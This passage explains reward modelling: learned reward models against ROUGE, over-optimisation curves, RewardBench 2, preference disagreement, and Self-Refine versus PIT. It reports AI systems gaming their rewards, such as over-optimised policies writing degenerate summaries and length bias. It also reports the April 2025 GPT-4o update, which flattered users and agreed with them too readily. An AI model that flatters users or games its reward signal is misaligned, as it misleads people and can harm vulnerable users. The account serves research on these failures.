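In the first, Stiennon and colleagues took pairs of summaries and checked how often each score was higher for the summary a labeller had chosen. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model, so a score could not do well just by being higher for a better model's summaries. Random guessing would match the labeller's choice 50% of the time.

| Predictor of a labeller's choice | Summaries from the 1.3B imitation model | From the 6.7B imitation model | From the 6.7B feedback model |
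|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7B reward model | 71% | 70% | 62% |
| 1.3B reward model | 66% | 68% | 57% |
| ROUGE | 58% | 57% | 50% |
| Length (longer is better) | 54% | 57% | 56% |
| Amount copied from the post | 58% | 56% | 53% |

The larger reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as a second labeller did. ROUGE predicted the choice about 57% of the time on the imitation models' summaries, slightly better than chance. On the feedback model's summaries, it did no better than chance, and always picking the longer summary would have been more accurate.

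Labellers also agreed with one another less often about the feedback model's summaries, which accounts for part of the fall. Their 60% agreement rate is a rough estimate, with a standard error of six points. The reward model's lead over chance shrank from about 20 points to 12, while ROUGE's lead of about 7 points disappeared.

The reward model's results on news articles are less impressive. It was trained without any comparisons of news summaries, yet it predicted labellers' choices 66.5% of the time, almost as well as another labeller (66.9%) and much better than ROUGE (55%). But summary length alone, which requires no training, came close at 62%.

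### Why ROUGE fails on better summaries

Serious faults in weak summaries often lower their ROUGE scores. A summary that misses the subject of the post shares few words with the reference, so its score is rightly low. Once a model covers the main points nearly every time, its summaries differ mostly in phrasing and small errors. Phrasing can greatly change how many words a summary shares with the reference without making it better or worse, while a wrong name or a missing "not" barely changes that number.

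The reference summary also stops being a good standard once a model writes better than the author, because sounding more like the author no longer improves the model's summaries. Labellers preferred the larger feedback model's summary to the author's about 70% of the time. On Reddit posts, the feedback models had slightly lower average ROUGE scores than the imitation models, although people clearly preferred the feedback models' summaries. ROUGE therefore failed at ranking whole systems, which it is supposed to do well.

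Other research suggests that similarity between summaries makes them as hard to rank as high quality does. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, found that automatic metrics disagree with one another within any narrow band of scores, low or high. They suspect that summaries in such a band are too alike to rank easily. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that two similar systems are much harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

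Whether a metric fails can depend on the dataset. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) measured how well metrics tracked human scores as the comparison narrowed to the best few systems. On two datasets, the correlation fell and even became negative. For a set of systems that copy sentences from news articles, ROUGE became more accurate.

Developers can also refit a reward model as outputs improve, but they can update ROUGE only by writing better references. The data for Stiennon and colleagues' final reward models included more than 8,000 comparisons between summaries from policies trained on an earlier reward model.

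### Picking the best of many samples

The second experiment used best-of-n sampling, with either ROUGE or one of three reward models scoring the samples. The researchers used the 1.3-billion-parameter imitation model to generate up to 2,048 summaries of a post, then asked labellers to compare the highest-scoring one with the reference summary.

As the number of samples grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE peaked sooner and at a substantially lower quality than those chosen by any of the reward models, and then got worse much faster.

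People preferred the summaries selected with the reward models to those selected with ROUGE, even though ROUGE compares each summary with the human-written reference, whereas the reward models were given only the post and the summary. The summary with the highest ROUGE out of 2,048 is the closest in wording to the one the post's author wrote. Outside an experiment there would usually be no reference, so nobody could select summaries with ROUGE.

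The experiment involved no reinforcement learning with ROUGE, so it does not show how a large model trained that way would have performed. Earlier results from Paulus et al. and Böhm et al. suggest that it would have done poorly, but their models were much smaller.

### What the reward model had learned

Stiennon and colleagues tested what the reward model responded to by giving it pairs of summaries with a known difference. In one test they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that the wrong person did or said something. This change keeps nearly all the words, as in the library example. The larger reward model scored the original higher 97% of the time.

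In another test, labellers made small edits to improve a summary, and other labellers compared the two versions without knowing which was edited. They preferred the edited version 84% of the time, and the reward model scored it higher 83% of the time. The reward model was also sensitive to sentence order, which has little effect on ROUGE scores. When the researchers shuffled the first three sentences of a post, the reward model scored the original order higher in about three quarters of cases.

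Other tests revealed odd preferences in the reward models. When a post's title was used as its summary, the larger model scored the title higher about 40% of the time if it was repeated, although repetition does not improve a summary. Many of the Reddit posts ask for advice, and the smaller model had learned to favor summaries that do the same. When the researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries of posts that told embarrassing stories and did not ask for advice, the smaller model scored the longer version higher about two thirds of the time, compared with a quarter for the larger model.

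### The bias towards length

When an edit improved a summary by making it shorter, people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. For edits that made the summary longer, the model's rate was almost the same as people's. The model had learned that people tend to prefer longer summaries, and it applied this even when the shorter one was better.

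OpenAI reports that labellers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models learned to write them, up to the maximum length allowed. To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicts people's choices based on the policy that wrote each summary and the summaries' relative lengths. They then used it to calculate the results for summaries of equal length. The larger feedback model's result fell from 70% to about 65%, and length accounted for about a third of its lead over the imitation model of the same size.

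It is unclear how much of this is a fault, because a longer summary within the 48-token limit can cover more of the post, and coverage is one of the things people want. The 14-point gap on shortening edits is clearer evidence of error, because the reward model's choices differed from people's there.

### Too much optimisation

The reward model also failed when the researchers optimized policies too strongly against it. As they weakened the KL penalty across a series of policies trained against an earlier version of the model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

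A 28-year-old man posted that he wanted to take up gymnastics and wondered whether it was too late. An over-optimised policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summaries of other posts were similar, with "stubbornly", a run of question marks and a plea for help at the end. The summaries usually still conveyed the gist of the post. This policy had reached a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy.

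ROUGE can also be over-optimised, as the racing summary shows, so over-optimisation is not a reason to prefer it to a reward model. In the best-of-n test, summaries could be optimised further against the reward models than against ROUGE before quality fell. But somebody still has to decide when to stop, and the researchers found that point by asking people to judge the summaries.

### The price of the comparisons

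ROUGE needs one reference summary per document, and Reddit users had already written these for free. The human comparisons for the reward model took thousands of hours of labellers' time and much of the researchers' own. Training the larger policy by reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running 320 specialised processors for a day.

More data of the same kind would have improved the reward model only modestly. Each doubling of the number of comparisons raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, so going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 would add about 3.3 points. Each doubling of the model's size raised accuracy by about 1.8 points.

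Labellers could instead have spent their time writing good summaries for the model to imitate, replacing the uneven ones that Reddit users had posted. Stiennon and colleagues did not test this because it would have cost too much, so part of the feedback model's lead over imitation may come from the quality of the labellers' work rather than from the reward model.

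## A reward signal from user ratings: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to chatbot replies. Users give these ratings for whatever reason they like, whereas the people who judged Reddit summaries for OpenAI in 2020 followed written instructions, and researchers checked their choices. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began to withdraw the new version because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

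Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by exploiting evaluators' quirks to make a reply look better than it is.

### The update and its rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company makes such updates. The company first trains the model to imitate good replies, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These reflect whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The signals and their weights together determine which replies training makes more likely.

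The April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers the clicks generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the clicks had probably amplified the shift towards agreeable replies.

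Each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how changes that seem harmless separately can favor flattery when combined. Suppose the mix of signals scores a candid reply 0.4 points above a flattering one, and two changes each cut this lead by 0.3. Either change alone leaves the candid reply 0.1 ahead, but together they put the flattering reply 0.2 ahead. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the candid reply by 2.7 after one change, and the odds of the flattering reply by 7.4 after both.

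Before launch, the update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and then in an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new model and the company looks at their ratings and habits. Drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for The New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that OpenAI tested a handful of versions this way. One, known internally as HH, reportedly stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back every day.

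Some expert testers thought that HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers worried more about its tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. But employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company launched HH because users in the test had liked it. OpenAI later said this decision was wrong.

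OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. One jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's launch tests for the update measured it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

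### Gaps in OpenAI's account

OpenAI does not say how it turned the clicks into a reward signal. It may have fitted a separate reward model to them, added them to the data for an existing one, or used them in some other way. It also does not say what the primary signal was, how the signals were weighted, or how much each change contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen ChatGPT's memory of past conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

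According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, teams inside the company reached a firmer conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Two facts complicate this. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as a regular part of how the company teaches its models, so this feedback had apparently influenced earlier versions too. The March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, which a signal new in April cannot explain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called more than one recent update "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept the March version because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

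The episode is therefore good evidence that a sycophantic model can win users' approval in a test, but weaker evidence that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings made the model sycophantic.

### Approval now and judgement later

In its first statement, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Short-term feedback and long-term satisfaction can favour different responses. Suppose 60% of users prefer a flattering comment on their business plan to a candid one when they first read it. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the flattering comment log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher. If only 30% of the same users still preferred flattery after a month of running the business, a model fitted to their new choices would score the candid comment 0.85 higher. The training formula is the same in both cases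 and does not distinguish a first reaction from a considered judgement.

But long-term satisfaction is hard to measure. Users of HH came back more often, so counting return visits would also have favoured the sycophantic model.

The conflict continued after the rollback. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating model, and some users complained that it was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Nobody can attribute those cases to one update, and some involved other versions. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that the attorneys general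 of 42 US states served OpenAI with a subpoena on 12 June 2026, demanding records on subjects including sycophancy.

### Agreement and length as shortcuts

A reward model can fail by predicting people's choices badly, or by predicting them well when those choices do not reflect what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments on over-optimisation measure only the first kind of failure. The success of HH in the A/B test suggests that the second kind mattered in April 2025. Using a larger reward model and more comparisons reduces the first kind, but if people choose flattery, it only makes the model better at predicting that choice.

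Length is easier to study than agreement because a program can count words. Gao's group had seen trained policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. They suggest that because informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model can learn to associate length with quality, and the policy then adds length without adding information.

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, built reward models from ten language models and trained them on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic that is unrelated to OpenAI's version HH. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, which measures how well scores separate preferred from rejected replies (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then gave each model four extra inputs: the reply's length, whether it refuses the request, its toxicity score, and its similarity in meaning to the prompt.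 All ten improved, and the best reached 0.84.

This is a learned score with hand-designed features, much like the editor's formula with fitted weights. Each of the four features had only a weak effect on its own, and the gain came partly from how they interact with one another and with the text. Oprea and Bâra also found that the models' decisions depended more on supportive framing and safety in context than on single keywords. However, better prediction does not prove that the models judge quality better. If labellers favour long or supportive replies for poor reasons, a model that receives length as an input can reproduce that bias more exactly.

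*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, which covers DPO and similar methods, reports that adding a length correction to the training objective did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models with a smaller KL budget, relied more on length.

### A worked curve of over-optimisation

The 2020 summaries got better and then worse as training against the reward model went further. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern using a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, and optimised against reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. Their formulas for the gold score are d(a − b d) for best-of-n and d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence.

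The constants differ from one reward model to another. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.3, best-of-n gives:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 0.40 |
| 180,000 | 11.1 | 3.33 | 0 |

Quality peaks at 43 samples, and four samples already give nearly three quarters of the maximum gain. The small reward model's score rises roughly in proportion to d. Between 43 and 180,000 samples, that score about doubles, while the whole gain in quality disappears.

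For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 2.7 times that distance. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, it peaks at 0.90 at a KL divergence of 20 and returns to zero at a KL divergence of 148.

Gao's group chose the best-of-n formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. Of the two policy sizes they compared, the larger started out better and gained less from the reward model, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's.

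They give two main reasons why the gold score falls behind. The first is noise. If a reward model's score is true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow a normal distribution, then

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

When the error has a third of the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings three quarters of a point of quality. This noise slows the improvement but cannot reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the second reason, which is that optimisation leads to outputs unlike those the reward model trained on, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops holding.

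In one example, a reward model with only 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 samples, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it picked a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. A single riddle is noisy, but the last result shows that the gold model makes mistakes too.

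Fresh comparisons of the policy's current outputs should delay the decline. If the constants stay the same in every round, dividing training into k rounds with a new reward model for each adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. In the reinforcement learning example, using two rounds instead of one would raise the score at a KL divergence of 20 from 0.90 to 1.52. Gao and colleagues derived this without testing it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short. The gain also depends on the new labels being right, and new clicks from people who enjoy flattery would not correct a sycophantic model.

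### What later work changed

Aouad and colleagues explain why the gold score at first rises with the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The best of n independent answers beats the average by about σ√(2 log n), and the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is about log n. The gain is therefore about σ√(2 KL).

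The number of comparisons sets a second limit on the gain. M comparisons contain at most 2M different answers, and only those relevant to the prompt count, so the policy cannot expect to do better than the best of that many relevant draws. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If a dataset has 300,000 comparisons and one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt, at most 600 answers count, and a KL divergence beyond about 6.4, the natural logarithm of 600, cannot raise the limit on the gain.

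In the experiments with the smallest reward models, this square-root-of-log form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the two fit those runs almost equally well. The evidence for the square root is stronger with the larger reward models.

The exact formula for training is also uncertain, though the rise and fall it describes is much better established. For DPO and its relatives, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

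### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

Before using a reward model in training, developers can test it on answers whose ranking they already know. *RewardBench* (2024) did this with pairs of preferred and rejected answers to prompts on chat, reasoning and safety. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version with 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unreleased and taken from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing gets 25%. Reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first benchmark.

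The best system at publication was Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The table compares it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that the researchers prompted to act as a judge:

| Domain | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Mathematics | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
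| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Several equally good answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

Both did worst on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. A short program can check without error whether an answer follows such an instruction, and Malik and colleagues used programs like this to decide which answers were correct. For this kind of requirement, a hand-designed score is more accurate than a learned one and takes less computation.

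A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts its performance in some uses better than in others. The researchers had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between this score and the quality of a model's choices was 0.87.

They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy by PPO with 17 different reward models. Very weak reward models gave poor results, but those that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest scorers barely helped, because they had a different starting model from the policy's or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

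The first RewardBench was an even poorer guide to training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse results after RLHF.

### How far people disagree

Each correct answer in RewardBench 2 is correct for everyone, but many comparisons in preference data have no such answer. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) cite annotator agreement of only about 63% on Anthropic's HH data. They add that substantial disagreement remains in the newer HelpSteer3 dataset, even after careful filtering.

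Agreement of 63% limits how often any single score can match people's choices. If every pair of replies divides people in the same proportion, the split must be 75.5% to 24.5%, because 0.755² + 0.245² = 0.63. A score that always ranked the majority's choice higher would then match a randomly chosen person 75.5% of the time, and no score could do better. If some pairs divide people more evenly than others, the limit is lower.

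Random disagreement does limited harm to training. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiments with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true ranking. The gain still grew with the number of comparisons much as before, though the fit was slightly looser. When most labellers share a taste, however, more comparisons reinforce it in the reward model.

Disagreement between groups can also hide serious harm. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Siththaranjan and colleagues that applies when people differ in ways the data does not record. Ordinary training on their comparisons then ranks replies by how often each one wins, as a Borda count would, and ignores how much each person gains or loses. Suppose a flattering reply gives six users in ten a benefit of 1 each and does the other four harm of 5 each. The average effect is −1.4, but the reply wins 60% of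 comparisons and gets the higher score.

A reward model could take account of who is asking, though current ones do this poorly. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers. In each pair, one answer follows a particular user's written criteria and the other avoids them. The most accurate system, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer for 75.94% of the pairs in its best subject area. Five methods designed for preference data or personalisation scored between 49% and 68% after being fine-tuned for the task.

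Most of these systems received no information about the user, so their errors are not evidence that they misinterpreted such information. Some of their correct choices may have reflected general quality rather than the user's preferences, since human annotators rated the rejected answers slightly less helpful (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against 4.9 or more for the preferred answers). Even so, when Ma and colleagues judged the results of best-of-n and PPO by users' own criteria, scores on this benchmark predicted those results better than earlier benchmarks of personal preference did.

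Wang and colleagues use one reward model for everyone, but it produces a range of scores for each reply. The scores formed more separate clusters when human annotators disagreed more about a reply. Policies trained with this reward model also improved. Reinforcement learning still requires one number per reply, so developers must choose how to combine the scores. If they use the mean, many mildly pleased users can outweigh a few whom the reply harms. A more cautious rule would subtract a penalty when the scores vary widely, lowering the score of a reply that divides people.

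## Improving a draft: written instructions against learned preferences (2023)

Users often ask a chatbot to improve an answer it has already given. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that about 10% of 159,134 real ChatGPT queries asked for some kind of revision. To revise well, a model needs some idea of what would make the answer better. Self-Refine (2023) describes this in a prompt, while PIT ("implicit self-improvement", 2023) learns it from the comparisons that developers use to fit reward models.

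### Three prompts and a stopping rule

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use a single model with three prompts:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a draft.
2. **Feedback.** The model criticises the draft. Examples in the prompt show criticism that picks out a particular fault and proposes a particular change.
3. **Refine.** The model rewrites the draft, with all earlier drafts and criticisms in view.

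The second and third steps repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the loop reaches a limit, usually four rounds.

For chat replies, the feedback prompt is a rubric of ten qualities, such as relevance, safety and whether the reply is engaging, each marked out of 3. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis, and the model replies that it sounds like fun and is a great way to stay active. The model gives its reply 20 marks out of 30, with low marks for offering no information about the game. Its revision suggests beginner tutorials. At the end, the program returns the revision with the highest total and never the first draft, even if the draft scored higher.

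### Large gains in style, almost none in mathematics

These are the results with GPT-4, the strongest model in the study:

| Task | Measure | First draft | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat replies | Preferred by a model | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Preferred by a model | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Inventing an acronym | Preferred by a model | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4% | 56.2% |
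| Using 20 to 30 given words | Coverage | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

People also preferred the revised chat replies. In 100 comparisons, they chose the revision 54 times and the first draft 16 times, and called the rest equal. The judges were the researchers themselves, though they did not know which reply was the revision.

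GPT-4 had little room to improve in mathematics. GPT-3.5 had more, since it solved only 64.1% of the problems, but it did not improve at all. The models usually failed to notice their mistakes. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When a program checked solutions against the known answers and let the models revise only the wrong ones, GPT-3.5 rose to 68.9%.

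Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics. The feedback identified the wrong location for the error in 33% of them and proposed the wrong fix in 61%. The model misapplied good feedback in only 6%. Specific feedback helped more than generic feedback. ChatGPT's score for reversing sentiment was 43.2% with specific feedback, 31.2% with generic feedback, and zero with no feedback.

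### Learning the aim from comparisons

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, argue that people can rarely write down everything that makes an answer better. When they asked a model only to be more helpful, it tended to add detail and sometimes went off topic. Human preference data, however, already pairs a worse answer with a better one to the same prompt, so each pair is an example of an improvement.

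PIT uses these examples by changing each stage of RLHF. In the first stage, the model reads a prompt and the rejected answer and learns to write the preferred one. The reward model then learns to score a pair of answers by how much the new one improves on a reference answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trains the policy to write a new answer y that maximises

gap(y, y_ref) − β log [π(y|x, y_ref) / ρ(y|x, y_ref)]

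This is the usual RLHF objective, except that the policy receives the reference answer y_ref along with the prompt x, and the reward is the improvement of y over y_ref instead of the quality of y alone.

The gap model has to respect an ordering. If people preferred answer w to answer l, then

gap(w, l) ≥ gap(w, w) ≈ gap(l, l) ≥ gap(l, w)

Replacing the worse answer with the better one should score highest, replacing an answer with itself should score in the middle, and replacing the better with the worse should score lowest. The training loss applies the −log σ formula to all five pairs of replacements whose scores should differ.

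The two middle terms penalize the model for ignoring the reference. An early version without them learned to score only the new answer. A model that ignores the reference gives gap(w, l) and gap(w, w) the same value, so the loss for that pair stays at −log σ(0) = 0.69 however long training continues. The same happens with gap(l, l) and gap(l, w).

Wang's group used a gap model instead of the simpler method of subtracting one ordinary reward from another. One reason was that earlier research had found ordinary reward models unreliable at ranking two high-scoring answers, which a well-trained policy often produces. On summaries, the gap model matched people's choices more often than an ordinary reward model did (72.7% against 68.8% of 128 pairs), but on Anthropic's helpfulness data both matched 65.6%.

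### Why training takes two stages

PIT has to improve answers from a policy already trained with RLHF, which are hard to improve. GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the better answers in the helpfulness dataset in 72% of cases and preferred the dataset's answers in 17%. PIT's reinforcement learning therefore starts with the dataset's answers as references and only later uses the policy's own.

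PIT needed both training stages. A separate reward model compared its revisions with the original drafts. The fully trained model's revisions were rated better 14.0 percentage points more often than they were rated worse. With only the first stage, the gap was 4.4 points, because the model had never been trained on answers as good as the policy's. With only the second stage, it was 0.2 points, because the model rarely improved on such answers and so had little success to learn from.

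### Three verdicts on the same contest

For the main comparison, Wang and colleagues took drafts from a version of Google's PaLM 2 model that they had trained with RLHF on Anthropic's helpfulness data. PIT and Self-Refine each revised the drafts, and three kinds of judge compared the results:

| Judge | Examples | PIT better | Self-Refine better | PIT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128 | 38.28% | 42.19% | −3.91 |
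| Separate reward model | 1,000 | 41.3% | 37.6% | +3.70 |
| People | 170 | 47.06% | 23.53% | +23.53 |

The first two verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because neither is good evidence that one method is better. GPT-4 preferred Self-Refine on 54 answers and the other method on 49. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time. It would produce a gap at least as large as the reward model's, 413 to 376, about one time in five.

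The human evaluation was also small, with only five participants. Two of them judged each example, and a method won only if both chose it. Disagreements counted as ties. The percentages correspond to 80 wins for PIT, 40 for Self-Refine and 50 ties. A lead of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand, so these five people did prefer PIT, but they are too few to represent users in general.

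GPT-4's ratings differ from the human evaluators' by more than chance would easily explain. Wang's group attribute this to GPT-4's bias toward long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to produce. The instructions cannot explain the difference, because the evaluators and GPT-4 received the same ones, including a request to ignore length.

In the paper's example, a user asks where the name "Black Friday" comes from. Self-Refine's answer begins with traffic jams in Philadelphia but goes on to the stress of shopping, overspending and people who stay at home to avoid it. PIT's answer has two sentences, one about shops' accounts moving from red to black and one about crowds. GPT-4 preferred Self-Refine's answer, while the human judges preferred PIT's. PIT's answer was more focused, but it left out a relevant detail from the draft, that police in Philadelphia used the term for the chaos.

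The automatic judges may also be biased towards methods that resemble them. GPT-4 and Self-Refine both work from written prompts, and the separate reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as PIT. PIT's small lead under that reward model is therefore weaker support than the human result.

On a second dataset, where each request had several explicit requirements such as a set format, GPT-4 preferred PIT by 58 answers to 45. This 10.16-point lead could still be due to chance. PIT had trained on similar requests, so the result does not show that comparisons convey requirements better when people can write them down.

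### More rounds did not steadily help

Wang and colleagues also used both methods to revise 1,000 drafts five times. They used the separate reward model to compare every version and converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. The original drafts scored 921.

| Round | PIT | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1033 | 1001 |
| 2 | 1016 | 982 |
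| 3 | 1018 | 995 |
| 4 | 1036 | 990 |
| 5 | 1025 | 982 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. The differences between later rounds mean little, because shuffling the comparisons before calculating the ratings could change the order of those rounds. On Reddit summaries, PIT's rating peaked at 1049 in the second round and fell to 985 by the fourth.

Self-Refine had more chances to add material with each extra round. When asked how many terms a mayor can serve, it had added a list of a mayor's duties by the fifth round. PIT sometimes returned the same text twice, which could be used as a signal to stop.

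In the original Self-Refine experiments, more rounds helped when the goal was easy to check. Coverage of the required words rose from 29.0% to 49.7% over three rounds, averaged across three models. Scores for acronyms were less steady. One acronym's score went from 11 out of 25 to 17, then 12, then 17, as changes that improved one quality damaged another. The model assigned these scores itself, and later work on essays examined how such scores can become inflated over repeated revisions.

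### Was it a fair test of written instructions?

PIT's win in the human evaluation was against one particular Self-Refine prompt. The prompt instructed PaLM 2 to analyse whether the answer could be more helpful and stay on topic, then to rewrite it. It had no examples of good criticism and none of the ten marked qualities that Madaan's group used for chat replies. It also instructed the model to copy any parts of the draft it reused, which may be one reason Self-Refine often kept the whole draft and added to it when the researchers made the sampling less random. PIT still led by 9.2 points under the separate reward model when each method used its best setting for randomness, but the prompt stayed the same.

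The model behind Self-Refine had also been through RLHF on the same helpfulness data, so it was guided by what it had already learned about people's preferences as well as by the prompt. The experiment compares asking such a model to revise with training a second model of the same size to revise.

PIT's lead could thus come from practice in revising as much as from the learned aim. A model trained to revise with a written rubric as its reward would help separate the two, but the experiment did not include one. In *Evolving LLMs’ Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization*, Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that practice matters. They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to revise their answers with each of three prompts. In all nine combinations, a reward model scored the third revision lower than the first answer. After training on pairs of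 worse and better answers, much as in PIT's first stage, a model of similar size improved its answers over successive rounds.

Neither group found that a written critique helped a model trained to revise. In Zeng's experiments, revising directly worked better than having the model evaluate each answer first, largely because its evaluations were poor. Wang's group trained a version of PIT to write a reflection before each revision, and it did worse than the version without reflections. They suspected that the reflections in the training data were not good enough. Madaan's group had found that specific feedback did help prompted models, so the benefit seems to depend on how good the criticism is.

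### Newer models fix faults better than they find them

PaLM 2 is an old model by now, and a stronger one might need less help. Lee and colleagues tested 34 models from 2025 and earlier on 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items, and an answer passes only if GPT-4.1 marks every item as met. The models could revise their first answer up to four times under different conditions:

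| Condition | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4.7% | 29.5% |
| Revised without help | 4.6% | 31.3% |
| Revised with the full checklist | 48.2% | 75.8% |
| Revised after hearing which items failed | 69.7% | 94.7% |

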